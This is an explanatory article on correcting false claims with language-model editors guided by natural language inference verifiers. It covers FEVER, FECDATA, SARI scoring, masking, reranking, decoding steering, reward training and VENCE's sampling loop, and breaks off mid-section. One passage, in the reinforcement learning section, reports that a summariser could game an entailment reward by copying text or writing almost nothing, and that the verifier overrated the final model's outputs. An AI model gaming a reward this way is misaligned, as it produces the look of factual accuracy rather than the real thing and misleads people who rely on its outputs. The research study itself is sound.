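# Using natural language inference verifiers to steer language model edits toward factual correctness

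## What does it take to correct a false claim with a separate verifier?

In factual error correction, a system receives a sentence that may be false, called the claim, and a text to check it against, called the evidence. It has to produce a sentence that the evidence supports, changing the claim as little as it can. A language model, called the editor, can propose the changes, but a fluent rewrite may be as false as the original. Some methods therefore add a verifier, a separately trained model that only scores whether the evidence supports a proposed sentence.

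*Converge to the Truth* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses the claim "One True Thing is a German film" to demonstrate VENCE, a system whose verifier helps decide which edits to keep. Suppose the evidence describes One True Thing as a 1998 American drama film directed by Carl Franklin. A good correction is "One True Thing is an American film". An editor can go wrong in several ways. It might write "One True Thing is a French film", which is still false. It might write "One True Thing was directed by Carl Franklin", which is true but unrelated to the film's country of origin. Or it might delete "German" and leave "One True Thing is a film", which is true but contains very little information. This last edit was VENCE's own first proposal for the claim.

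Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*, require a correction to be grammatical and intelligible without further context, to be supported by the evidence, and to address the error in the claim. In their example, evidence might support rewriting "France is in South America" as "France is a republic", but the reader needs "France is in Europe". Chen and colleagues replace the third requirement with minimal change. They want the rewrite to keep as much of the original as possible, on the assumption that a similar sentence still makes the same point. Closeness is easier to measure than relevance but doesn't guarantee it, since a single deletion can turn a claim into "One True Thing is a film" without correcting the error. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CECOR*, study claims that combine several facts and also require the rewrite to resolve every error.

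Thorne and Vlachos report examples of these failures in real systems. A claim about the length of Maria Theresa's reign was rewritten as a statement about her date of birth. "Poldark aired on HBO" was rewritten as "Poldark premiered on TV" because the evidence did not name the right channel.

A verifier checks only whether the evidence supports a rewrite. A sound one would reject the French film rewrite and pass the others, including the one about the director and the bare "is a film". Another method has to ensure that the rewrite is fluent and close to the original. For example, *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction* (Huang, Chan and Ji, 2023) adds a measure of word overlap with the original claim to the verifier's score.

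### Natural language inference and fact verification

The verifier's task is a form of natural language inference (NLI), in which a model labels the relation between a premise and a hypothesis as entailment, contradiction or neutral. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) defined these labels in its instructions to crowdworkers, who read a premise and wrote three sentences: one that has to be true if the premise is (entailment), one that has to be false (contradiction), and one that the premise leaves open (neutral). For example, the premise that a Boston controller received a third transmission from American 11 at 8:34 entails that the controller got a third transmission. A premise about 8 million in relief for emergency housing leaves open whether the money was enough, so the claim that it was too little is neutral.

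The resulting corpus, MultiNLI, holds 433,000 pairs from ten genres of American English, including telephone conversations, travel guides, fiction and the report of the 9/11 commission, but not Wikipedia. Four more workers labeled each development and test pair. All five labels agreed on 58.2% of these pairs, and individual labels matched the majority 88.7% of the time. Even people disagree on borderline pairs. For example, one worker thought "I am a lacto-vegetarian" entails "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy", but the majority did not.

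Fact verification involves finding evidence and then applying NLI, with the evidence as premise and the claim as hypothesis. A widely used dataset for this task is *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), which was built from Wikipedia. Annotators wrote short claims based on sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular pages, then altered the claims by rephrasing them, negating them, making them more general or more specific, or replacing part of them with something similar or dissimilar. For example, they changed "Barack Obama toured the UK" to "Barack Obama visited France" and "Obama has never been to the UK before". In a separate round, annotators who did not know which sentence each claim was based on classified 185,445 claims as SUPPORTED, REFUTED or NOTENOUGHINFO, and recorded the sentences that justified each SUPPORTED or REFUTED label. The researchers checked 227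 examples and found wrong labels in four.

FEVER's SUPPORTED label corresponds to entailment, REFUTED to contradiction and NOTENOUGHINFO to neutral. The correspondence is inexact because the two datasets treat background knowledge differently. Williams and colleagues told their workers to use both the premise and their knowledge of the world. Under the FEVER guidelines, annotators could use common sense but not their own world knowledge. For example, many readers would think that a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer contradicts the claim "Shakira is Canadian". Thorne and colleagues advised the label NOTENOUGHINFO, because the sentence doesn't rule out her holding both citizenships. Models trained on the two datasets therefore learn slightly different notions of support.

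To train such a classifier, researchers nowadays start from a model that has already learned general patterns of language from large amounts of text. Chen and colleagues used two, BERT and the larger RoBERTa, and trained them further on FEVER for five passes through the data. The model reads the claim together with the evidence and outputs one number for each label, $z_S$, $z_R$ and $z_N$. A standard formula turns these numbers into probabilities, and training adjusts the model so that the label the annotators chose becomes more probable. The probability of the SUPPORTED label for a claim $x$ and evidence $E$ is the support score:

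$$P(\text{SUPPORTED} \mid x, E) = \frac{e^{z_S}}{e^{z_S} + e^{z_R} + e^{z_N}}$$

In an invented example, a verifier's outputs for "One True Thing is a German film" are −1 for supported, 3 for refuted and 0 for not enough information. The support score is then 0.37 / (0.37 + 20.09 + 1), or about 0.02. If the outputs for the American rewrite are 3, −1 and 0, its support score is about 0.94. An editor can use the difference between two scores to choose between rewrites. However, the score is strictly a degree of confidence in a label, and Chen and colleagues concede that nothing in their verifier's design enables it to detect when the evidence supports one claim more than another.

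The NOTENOUGHINFO label adds a further complication, because FEVER has no annotated evidence for these claims and a classifier needs text as input alongside each claim. Thorne and colleagues tried two substitutes: a random sentence from Wikipedia, and a sentence from the page that their search system ranked closest to the claim. With the correct evidence supplied, their best classifier reached 88.0% accuracy after training on random sentences and 80.8% after training on nearby ones. The order reversed in the full system, which had to find the evidence itself and received credit only when it found the right sentences. There, training on random sentences gave 23.5% and training on nearby ones gave 32.6%. The classifier whose only examples of missing information were irrelevant sentences tended to mistake related but uninformative text for support or refutation. This matters for correction,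 where the evidence is nearly always on topic and the verifier has to determine whether it supports the specific claim in the rewrite.

### Support by the evidence and truth in the world

A support score measures how well a text supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, so a false claim can score high and a true one can score low.

In an example from Huang and colleagues, a system rewrites the false claim "COVID-19 is not infectious" to say that most people who catch the disease will recover. The new sentence is true, but the evidence contains nothing about recovery, so a verifier is right to reject it. A reader who sees the sentence out of context might also conclude that precautions are unnecessary. Huang and colleagues recommend the correction "COVID-19 is highly contagious" instead. They call the sentence about recovery factual because it agrees with the facts, but unfaithful because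 the evidence doesn't support it.

The opposite case occurs in FEVER itself, where Thorne and colleagues found one Wikipedia page that listed Pakistan's economy as the 41st largest in the world and another that listed it as the 42nd. A verifier that reads the pages separately should accept both figures, though at most one is right. The researchers also told annotators that some source sentences might be inaccurate and not to check them. They chose the labels SUPPORTED and REFUTED instead of TRUE and FALSE because they did not consider Wikipedia the only source worth consulting.

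A correction in this sense makes a claim agree with a chosen text, so it can be no better than that text. This distinction also affects testing. If the search for evidence finds nothing useful and the editor fixes the error from what it learned in training, a comparison with the reference correction counts this as a success. Huang and colleagues regard such a fix as a hallucination that happens to be right, so they give their system evidence that annotators have already selected.

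### Why the judge is a separate model

One could also train an editor without a verifier, directly on pairs of false and corrected claims, which works rather well where such pairs exist. Thorne and Vlachos trained T5, a general text-to-text model from Google, on such pairs and had human raters assess 200 outputs per system. With automatically retrieved evidence, T5 produced satisfactory corrections in 48.9% of cases, compared with 40.0% for their best system trained without pairs.

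Pairs of false claims and their corrections are hard to obtain. Judging a claim only requires choosing a label, whereas correcting one requires writing a new sentence, and there may be several acceptable versions. Labelled datasets have accumulated for years, with MultiNLI and FEVER alone providing over 600,000 examples, but large collections of corrections have not. Zhu and colleagues still named this scarcity as a major obstacle in 2026. One of their benchmarks had no pairs, so they made a test set by inserting errors into correct claims.

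The usual way around the shortage is distant supervision, in which the editor learns from data that people made for another task. For example, a researcher can take a supported claim, such as "One True Thing is an American film", blank out "American", and train the editor to restore it using the evidence. Given a false claim with the wrong word blanked out, the editor should fill the gap with something the evidence supports. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from a second type of distant supervision, in which the signal comes from a verifier, a model trained for NLI or fact verification on claims that annotators have labelled. The verifier's scores can indicate which words are suspect or which of several rewrites to keep.

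Filling gaps can correct a claim only if the gaps cover the error. In one of Thorne and Vlachos's examples, nearly every word of the claim "Ghost, the film was released in 1994" was removed except the year, which was the error. The evidence gave 1990, so filling the gaps could not have produced a suitable correction. More recent methods start with true claims, automatically introduce errors, and train an editor on the resulting pairs of false and true claims. Zhu and colleagues break a complex claim into steps of reasoning and introduce errors one step at a time, because swapping a name or date does not adequately imitate an error that spans several facts.

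### The correction dataset FECDATA

Thorne and Vlachos trained T5 on pairs that were a by-product of FEVER. FEVER's annotators wrote true statements from Wikipedia and then altered them, and the originals remained in the project's intermediate annotations. Thorne and Vlachos released these originals as reference corrections. Chen and colleagues call the dataset FECDATA, and most of the experiments on verifier-guided editing use it.

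| Split | Supported claims | Refuted claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 37,961 | 20,075 | 58,036 |
| Validation | 1,477 | 2,091 | 3,568 |
| Test | 1,593 | 2,289 | 3,882 |

Thorne and Vlachos give 3,891 as the test total, but their rows add up to 3,882. Santra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) also give 3,882 in *Mask-to-Correct+*. No entity appears in both the training and the test claims. A distantly supervised editor such as VENCE's learns from the supported training claims and their evidence, and does not see the refuted claims paired with their corrections.

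Supported claims make up 41% of the test set and are included to test whether a system leaves correct sentences alone. Huang and colleagues object that the data do not quite serve this purpose. The reference is always the statement before alteration, but some alterations, such as rephrasing, leave a claim supported. A system that sensibly returns such a claim unchanged then differs from the reference and scores lower.

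The errors in FECDATA may not closely resemble those that people make by accident. Thorne and Vlachos acknowledge that the dataset tests whether a system can undo annotators' alterations, and Chen and colleagues call it too small and simple to reflect real errors. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) raises the same objection because FEVER's annotators made their sentences false on purpose. The study classified the errors reported in 234 Japanese correction articles and found that wrong words and wrong numbers were frequent. Results on FECDATA are therefore evidence about short encyclopedic claims with deliberate errors, and extending them to newspaper copy or chatbot output requires further argument.

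### How SARI scores a correction

The usual automatic measure on FECDATA is SARI, which Wei Xu and colleagues designed for text simplification. It compares three sentences: the source (here the false claim), the system's output and the reference correction. The comparison uses n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, with n from 1 to 4. If $S$, $C$ and $R$ are the sets of n-grams in source, output and reference, and no n-gram occurs twice, the components are as follows:

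- Keep is the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for n-grams carried over from the source. Precision is $|S \cap C \cap R| / |S \cap C|$ and recall is $|S \cap C \cap R| / |S \cap R|$.
- Delete is the precision of the removals, that is, the share of the n-grams in $S$ but not in $C$ that are also absent from $R$.
- Add is the F1 score for new n-grams. Precision is the share of those in $C$ but not in $S$ that appear in $R$, and recall is the share of those in $R$ but not in $S$ that appear in $C$.

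SARI is the mean of the three components, each averaged over the four values of n. Papers usually report the score multiplied by 100.

Suppose the source is "One True Thing is a German film", the reference is "One True Thing is an American film" and the output is "One True Thing is a film", ignoring full stops. For single words, the output keeps six words of the source, and all but "a" are in the reference, so precision is 5/6. The output contains all five words that the source and reference share, so recall is 1, which gives a Keep score of 0.909. The only word removed is "German", which is not in the reference, so Delete is 1. The reference adds "an" and "American", but the output adds no new words, so Add is 0. The same procedure applies to longer n-grams.

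| n | Keep precision | Keep recall | Keep | Delete | Add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 5/5 | 0.909 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 3/3 | 0.857 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 2/2 | 0.800 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/1 | 0.667 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.808 | 1 | 0 |

SARI is (0.808 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.603, or 60.3. Calculating SARI the same way for other outputs helps interpret this score.

| Output | Keep | Delete | Add | SARI |
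|---|---|---|---|---|
| One True Thing is an American film | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One True Thing is an American drama film | 100 | 100 | 62.9 | 87.6 |
| One True Thing is a film | 80.8 | 100 | 0 | 60.3 |
| One True Thing is a French film | 80.8 | 100 | 0 | 60.3 |
| One True Thing was directed by Carl Franklin | 55.4 | 68.8 | 0 | 41.4 |
| One True Thing is a German film (unchanged) | 61.8 | 0 | 0 | 20.6 |

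The Add score is the most important one to check, because an editor can score well on Keep and Delete without supplying the right fact. SARI's calculation doesn't use the evidence, which is why the false French rewrite scores the same as the empty one. Still, Thorne and Vlachos found that SARI correlated at 0.92 with human judgements of whether the evidence supports a rewrite, and at 0.91 with judgements of whether the rewrite corrects the error.

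Two versions of the SARI code are in use, and their scores can differ considerably. Xu's original, in *SARI*, counts zero divided by zero as 0. Hugging Face's *SARI metric* counts it as 1 and also computes recall for Keep differently. The difference shows whenever an output removes or adds nothing. The unchanged German claim scores 20.6 with the original code and 53.9 with Hugging Face's. A true claim that the system rightly leaves unchanged, with an identical reference, scores 33.3 with the original and 100 with Hugging Face's. Thorne and Vlachos used the original.

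Comparing SARI scores across papers therefore requires caution. Thorne and Vlachos's distantly supervised T5 scores 47.8 in their own experiments, 36.0 in Huang and colleagues' experiments, and 35.0 with retrieved evidence in Santra and colleagues' experiments. Differences in the evidence used, how words are selected for blanking out, and the scoring code could each explain part of the gap. Comparisons between systems within a single paper are much safer.

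## At what points in a rewrite can the verifier act?

Before the editor writes, a verifier can decide whether a statement needs revision and pick out the words to replace. It can influence the choice of each word during writing and rank the finished rewrites afterwards. It can also supply a reward for training the editor. When the verifier acts matters a lot. In Chen and colleagues' FECDATA results, an editor scored worse when a verifier chose which words to replace, and better when a verifier ranked its finished sentences.

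### Choosing which words to replace

An editor that fills gaps needs a masker, a component that decides where the gaps go. Shah, Schuster and Barzilay (2019), in *Automatic Fact-Guided Sentence Modification*, used a verifier to train one. They wanted to update outdated Wikipedia sentences, so in their task the sentence to correct comes from Wikipedia and a short true statement serves as the evidence. Their idea was that a sentence stops contradicting the evidence once the conflicting words are gone. The masker therefore looks for a small set of words whose removal makes the verifier's verdict neutral. In training it minimises

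$$-\log P(\text{neutral} \mid S_m, E) + \frac{\lambda}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} m_i$$

Here $S_m$ is the sentence after masking, $E$ is the evidence, $l$ is the number of words, and $m_i$ is 1 if the masker removes word $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The first term falls as the remaining words become more neutral, and the second penalizes masking with weight $\lambda$. During training, $m_i$ can take values between 0 and 1, which makes it possible to calculate how masking a word slightly more would change the neutral probability. The verifier stays fixed. A separate network then writes the new sentence from the remaining words and the evidence.

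With the setting that Shah and colleagues chose, the masks covered 26.3% of the words, and the verifier classified 80.0% of the test pairs as neutral after masking. The researchers also marked the smallest sufficient masks by hand for 151 pairs. The masker covered 75.1% of the words in these masks, but only 27.2% of the words it masked needed masking. For example, one sentence described Albert S. Ruddy as a Canadian-born producer born on March 28, 1940, and the evidence gave his year of birth as 1930. The system corrected the year, but it also masked the correct details "March 28" and "Canadian-born" and replaced them with "December 18" and "Chinese-born".

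Thorne and Vlachos tried this masker with T5 as the editor. They also tried LIME, a general tool for explaining classifiers, which repeatedly alters the claim, records how the verifier's output changes, and fits a linear model to estimate how much each word mattered. Their baseline needs no verifier and masks every word of the claim that doesn't occur in the evidence. Chen and colleagues call the baseline system T5MC and the system with verifier-chosen masks T5MC-V. The table gives their SARI scores and those of two variants that rank 20 finished rewrites.

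| System | Keep | Delete | Add | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5MC | 65.2 | 62.7 | 15.5 | 47.8 |
| T5MC, best of 20 | 66.2 | 64.3 | 17.1 | 49.2 |
| T5MC-V | 61.1 | 54.3 | 19.4 | 44.9 |
| T5MC-V, best of 20 | 63.0 | 55.7 | 24.1 | 47.6 |

The components for T5MC-V are those Thorne and Vlachos report for LIME. Their printed overall score is 41.9, but the three components average 44.9. Shah and colleagues' masker did about as well, at 45.2. The rule and LIME differed more in human ratings than in SARI. Raters judged 40.0% of the rule's outputs to be satisfactory corrections, compared with 24.0% of LIME's.

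T5MC-V scores lower than T5MC because it removes many words that should have stayed, although it adds more of the right ones. LIME masked four consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) in 32% of claims, compared with 9% for the rule. When most of a claim is masked, too little text is left for the editor to recover what the claim was about. By contrast, with retrieved evidence, Shah and colleagues' masker masked nothing in 41% of claims, and the editor then copied those claims unchanged.

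Poor evidence explains some of these failures but probably not the overall result. With evidence selected by annotators, Chen and colleagues report scores of 44.7 for T5MC-V and 48.3 for T5MC, so the gap remains. A more basic problem is that the words that most affect a verdict aren't necessarily the wrong ones. In "One True Thing is a German film", masking the title would leave a sentence that the evidence neither supports nor refutes, which is the result a neutrality masker is designed to produce. Masking "German" might not, because the evidence supports the rest of the sentence. The word-matching rule masks only "German", because every other word occurs in the evidence.

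The rule's success may be partly due to FECDATA, where annotators often made a claim false by swapping in a word from elsewhere. The rule would miss a wrong word that occurs in the evidence, and it would mask a correct word that the evidence expresses with a synonym. But it takes very little compute, whereas Thorne and Vlachos needed about a day to run LIME on the training claims, compared with about two hours to train the editor.

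### Ranking finished rewrites

A verifier can also act after the editor has produced several rewrites, by scoring each one so that the system can keep the highest. For the "best of 20" rows in the table, Chen and colleagues took 20 outputs per claim and ranked them with their BERT verifier. T5MC gained 1.4 points. T5MC-V gained 2.7, which brought it almost level with the unranked T5MC and made up most of the loss caused by its masks.

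The gains are small because ranking can only choose among the rewrites the editor generates. If the masker leaves an incorrect word unmasked, all 20 rewrites may contain it. VENCE, which uses the same verifier to help accept or reject individual edits, reached 53.6.

ZeroFEC, the system of Huang and colleagues, gets more varied candidates by asking questions about the claim. It works in five steps, and one of their examples is a claim that Fuller House won't air on Netflix:

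1. The system extracts every unit of information from the claim, including noun phrases, verb phrases, names and negations. One of these is "won't air on Netflix".
2. A question generator writes a question that the unit would answer: "Does Fuller House air on Netflix?"
3. A question-answering model answers from the evidence: "Yes".
4. Another model turns the question and answer into a statement: "Fuller House airs on Netflix."
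5. An NLI model scores each statement, and the system outputs the best one.

The NLI model is DocNLI, which learned from pairs with document-length premises. Huang and colleagues chose it because earlier work had found models trained on sentence pairs unsuited to longer texts. The score of a candidate $S$, given evidence $E$ and the original claim $C$, is

$$V(S) = \text{DocNLI}(S, E) + \text{ROUGE-1}(S, C)$$

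ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words between the candidate and the claim. The Fuller House correction scored 0.72 for entailment and 0.71 for overlap. The original claim is also a candidate, with an overlap of 1, so the system can leave a true claim unchanged. It chooses a correction only if the gain in entailment exceeds the loss in overlap, so the size of the verifier's scores matters as well as their order.

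Applying the formula to the One True Thing example, with invented support scores, shows what the overlap term does.

| Candidate | Support score | ROUGE-1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One True Thing is a German film (original) | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| One True Thing was directed by Carl Franklin | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.35 |
| One True Thing is an American film | 0.94 | 0.71 | 1.65 |
| One True Thing is a film | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.87 |

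The overlap term ranks the irrelevant sentence about the director below the good correction, but it ranks the empty sentence first because a deletion adds no new words. ZeroFEC guards against this mostly through its earlier steps, which replace a unit of the claim with an answer from the evidence instead of deleting it.

In a human evaluation of 100 FEVER claims, raters found 79.7% of ZeroFEC's outputs faithful to the evidence, compared with 50.9% for a T5 model trained on pairs of false and corrected claims. Huang and colleagues then examined 50 of ZeroFEC's failures and traced the vast majority to DocNLI's scores. Because DocNLI is the last component, many failures are bound to be traced to it, since a bad question or answer affects the output only if DocNLI accepts the resulting sentence. ZeroFEC needs three to four times the running time and memory of similar-sized systems.

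### Steering the editor word by word

Language models write one token at a time, choosing each based on the probabilities of the possible tokens. A verifier can change those probabilities before the model chooses, which avoids writing whole sentences only to discard them. Research on this approach has mostly covered writing summaries and describing data, not correcting claims.

Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, worked on turning database entries into sentences. They trained a classifier, which they call a critic, to estimate whether the text so far matches the data. At each step the system adds the critic's opinion to the language model's:

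$$\text{score}(y_i) = \ln P_{\text{LM}}(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x) + \lambda \ln P_{\text{critic}}(\text{match} \mid y_{\le i}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the data, $y_{<i}$ is the text so far, $y_i$ is a possible next token, and $\lambda$ sets the critic's influence. Suppose the language model has written "One True Thing is a film from" and assigns "Germany" a probability of 0.6 and "America" 0.3, while the critic assigns them 0.02 and 0.9. With $\lambda$ at 0.25, the value in most of the experiments, the weighted products are about 0.23 and 0.29, so "America" wins narrowly. If the language model's probabilities had been 0.7 and 0.2, "Germany" would have won, because a large enough gap between those probabilities can outweigh the critic.

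To save time, the critic scored only the five most probable tokens at each step. Its scores for very short openings were unreliable, so Lango and Dušek raised $\lambda$ gradually over the first five tokens. In a blind evaluation of 100 examples, the share of outputs with a major unsupported statement fell from 40% to about 30% with the three best critics.

A critic's accuracy on labelled examples did not predict how well it guided writing. One critic, trained on errors proposed by a general language model, was 93.1% accurate and raised the score on an NLI-based measure from 0.841 to 0.859. Another, trained on complete sentences from the generator it was meant to guide, was 92.9% accurate but lowered the score to 0.839.

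Ordinary NLI models are poorly suited to judging unfinished text because they were trained on complete sentences. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) redefines entailment so that the evidence entails an opening if some sensible continuation would produce a text that the evidence entails. For example, "One True Thing is a" passes this test, but "One True Thing is a German" fails. The training examples come from summaries in which the first unsupported phrase was known. Openings that end before that phrase are labeled as entailed, and openings that include all of it are labeled as not entailed.

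The resulting model, MiniTruePrefixes, was much better at finding errors early. When less than a third of a sentence had been written, its F1 score for detecting unsupported text was 27.0, compared with 4.9 for the same model before this extra training. But 27.0 is still low, and the verifier is least reliable early in a sentence, when intervening is most useful.

Harary and colleagues limit the damage by penalizing a token only when the verifier's entailment probability $p$ is below 0.5. They then add $\lambda \ln(p/(1-p))$, a negative number, to the token's score. On a set of BBC news articles, this raised the share of summary sentences that a different verifier accepted from 66.7% to 74.8% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and from 81.5% to 87.0% for one with 8 billion. Writing took up to 2.9 times as long with the small model and 1.4 times as long with the large one. An older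 method, which drafts a complete summary for each candidate token and scores the draft, was about 26 times slower than theirs. It can also reject a good opening because of an error later in the draft.

Two systems from 2026 steer writing with signals from inside the generator. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks image captions each time the model finishes naming an object, which avoids judging fragments. A small classifier uses the model's attention, the weights that govern which parts of the input it draws on, to detect unsupported objects. If an object seems unsupported, the system goes back to the point before the word, blocks the word and its synonyms, and continues from there. The method took 1.61 times as long as ordinary writing. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a method that uses a probe to predict each candidate token's risk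 from the model's internal state, then penalises risky tokens and favours safe ones. Neither system compares the words with a separate text, so neither has a verifier in the sense used in factual error correction.

### Deciding whether a statement needs revision

A verifier can also act as a gate that checks a finished statement and either passes it or sends it on for revision. Shah and colleagues' system already ended with a simple gate. If the verifier didn't find that the new sentence agreed with the evidence, the system gave the evidence more weight and wrote the sentence again, until the verifier found agreement or the weight reached a limit.

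Research-and-revise systems apply this to longer answers. The best known is *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022), which prompts large language models to find evidence for a text and revise it accordingly. *FastDC* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow of this type in detail. A language model writes questions about an answer, and a search system retrieves passages for each question. The same model then compares the answer with one passage at a time and decides whether the answer needs a change. If so, the model writes the revision in a separate call.

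The order of the checks matters because each one has to read the latest version of the answer. In Li and colleagues' example, one check corrects a museum's opening year from 1997 to 1998 while another is already examining the museum's location. The location check has to run again because the answer has changed since it read it. The gate here is a prompted language model, which is flexible but takes a lot of compute for every check.

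A small NLI model can do the routine checking. *Beyond Static Summarization* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents ProMem, a system that extracts facts from conversations so that a chatbot can recall them later. ProMem uses a version of RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI to check each stored entry against the most relevant turn of the conversation. The entry passes if the turn entails it. Otherwise, a language model splits the entry into single facts, and the NLI model checks each one. A language model then revises or discards any facts that fail.

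In this arrangement, an entry that the verifier wrongly rejects gets a second check and possibly a third, which uses some extra computation. A wrongly accepted entry is never checked again, so the threshold for passing should be strict, especially if errors are rare and there is enough compute for the extra checks.

Removing the whole verification step lowered the accuracy of the stored entries only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but it raised the share of the chatbot's answers containing made-up information from 17.4% to 21.4%. The step found errors in 8.4% of the items GPT-4o-mini extracted and 15.8% of those from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so most items never needed the more expensive model.

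### Rewarding the editor during training

The verifier can do all its work before anyone uses the editor. In reinforcement learning, a model writes a text, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make well-rewarded texts more likely. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used an NLI model to reward a summariser. The total reward for a summary $y$ of an article $x$ is

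$$(1-\alpha)\,\ln P_{\text{NLI}}(\text{entailment} \mid x, y) \;-\; \alpha \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first term rewards summaries that the article entails. The second penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, using the summary's probability before training ($\pi_{\text{old}}$) and during it ($\pi_{\text{new}}$). Without this penalty, the model could raise its reward by copying sentences from the article or writing almost nothing. Because of the logarithm, raising the entailment probability from 0.01 to 0.1 adds as much reward as raising it from 0.1 to 1, so the model learns mainly from summaries to which the verifier gives a very low entailment probability.

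Roit and colleagues compared this with a simpler use of the same verifier, deleting unsupported summaries from the training data. They tested two penalty strengths, together with different sampling settings. Human raters then judged whether the article fully supported each of 100 summaries per system.

| Training method | Accepted by the verifier (%) | Supported according to raters (%) | Average length in words | Words also in the article (%) |
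|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.9 | 27.3 | 21.7 | 68.9 |
| Ordinary training on filtered data | 74.5 | 31.3 | 20.7 | 69.2 |
| Reward, stronger penalty ($\alpha$ = 0.2) | 83.2 | 39.0 | 20.1 | 72.1 |
| Reward, weaker penalty ($\alpha$ = 0.1) | 94.7 | 56.6 | 17.7 | 75.0 |

Using the verifier as a reward helped far more than using it as a filter. The gains appear to be real, because the verifier's acceptance rate and the raters' rose by similar amounts, 31 and 29 percentage points. But anyone relying on the verifier alone would have thought the problem nearly solved, since it accepted 94.7% of the final model's summaries. The raters accepted only 56.6%, though they had instructions to answer "no" for even a slight deviation.

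The summaries also became shorter and closer to the article's wording, but the share that raters considered to contain the important information rose from 61.6% to 78.0%. This tendency is more worrying for claim correction, because a claim may contain only one fact, which a shorter version can lose.

Roit and colleagues gave the NLI reward only at the end of a summary, because their verifier couldn't evaluate unfinished text. The model therefore has to learn which words raised or lowered the reward without feedback on each one. Harary and colleagues suggest using their prefix verifier to reward individual tokens, but they leave this to future work.

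### What each use requires of the verifier

The five uses ask for different things, and a verifier that suits one may be useless for another.

| Use | What the verifier has to provide | Verifier calls for one rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing words to replace | The effect of each word on the verdict | One with a trained masker, many with LIME |
| Ranking rewrites | Scores that put rival sentences in the right order | One per candidate |
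| Steering word choice | Sound judgements of unfinished text | Several per token |
| Gating | A correct yes or no | One per statement and piece of evidence, more after a rejection |
| Training reward | A useful score for any text the editor might produce | None after training |

A verifier that scores every supported sentence 0.99 and every unsupported one 0.01 would be a perfect gate, but it couldn't choose between "One True Thing is an American film" and "One True Thing is a film", since both would score 0.99. Another verifier might rank every set of candidates correctly but score them all below 0.5, so a gate with a threshold of 0.5 would reject them all.

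Evidence from a related field supports choosing the score together with the method that uses it. *Score × Decoder* (Cheng, Lin and Yang, 2026) combined four ways of scoring a language model's answers to mathematics problems with three families of methods for using the scores. No score was best in every case, and how well each one worked depended on the method and on the model's ability. The scores came from the language model itself and the model was small, so the result is only suggestive for trained verifiers.

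The options also depend on access to the models. Training a masker as Shah and colleagues did requires the verifier's gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would alter its output. Commercial models behind an interface don't usually provide gradients. Steering word choice requires the editor's token probabilities, which Harary and colleagues name as a limitation of their method because commercial models don't usually provide those either. Training with a reward requires permission to change the editor's parameters. Ranking and gating need only finished text, so they work with any editor and any verifier.

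## How does a verifier steer a claim edit by edit?

VENCE changes a claim one word or name at a time. After each change, it scores the new sentence, keeps or rejects it, and tries another change from there. The verifier's gradients influence which word VENCE changes, and its support score helps determine whether the change stays. A bad edit usually wastes only one step, whereas a system that masks all the suspect words at once can't recover them.

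### Metropolis-Hastings sampling

The loop is a version of Metropolis-Hastings sampling, which physicists introduced in 1953 and W. K. Hastings generalized in 1970. Suppose we can give any sentence a positive score for how good it is, and we want to draw sentences at random so that one with twice the score comes up twice as often. To do this directly, we would have to add up the scores of every possible sentence. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about $2 \times 10^{31}$ seven-word sequences alone.

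Metropolis-Hastings avoids the sum by comparing two sentences at a time. From the current sentence $x$, a proposal distribution $g$ suggests a new sentence $x'$. The sampler moves to $x'$ with probability

$$A(x' \mid x) = \min\left\{1, \frac{\pi(x')\, g(x \mid x')}{\pi(x)\, g(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

and otherwise stays at $x$. Here $\pi(x)$ is the probability we want the sentence to have. The unknown sum divides both $\pi(x)$ and $\pi(x')$, so it cancels.

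An example with two sentences shows why the rule works. Suppose "One True Thing is an American film" has the number 3, "One True Thing is a film" has the number 1, and the sampler always proposes switching to the other sentence. It accepts every move from the shorter sentence to the longer one, and accepts each move back with probability 1/3. In the long run, it spends three quarters of its time on the longer sentence. Moves from the shorter sentence to the longer one then make up 1/4 × 1 = 1/4 of all steps, and moves back make up 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4. Statisticians call this equality detailed balance. A sampler that has it for every pair of sentences, and can get from any sentence to any other, will eventually visit sentences in proportion to their numbers.

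The $g$ terms correct for lopsided proposals. If the sampler proposes going from $x$ to $x'$ ten times as often as the reverse, these terms divide the ratio by ten.

Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) applied the method to sentences in *CGMH*, where each proposal inserts, deletes or replaces a single word. These edits can turn any sentence into any other, since the sampler can delete every word of the first and insert every word of the second. The sampler is guaranteed to produce sentences in the right proportions only in the limit of many steps, and its early samples depend on the starting sentence. For paraphrasing and correction, Miao and colleagues therefore started from the original sentence, which already resembles the sentences they wanted.

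### The energy of a sentence

To use this method for correction, VENCE needs a number for how good a sentence is. It computes an energy $\mathcal{E}(x)$, a term from physics, and sets $\pi(x)$ proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{E}(x)}$, so sentences with lower energy are more probable. Chen and colleagues add up three terms:

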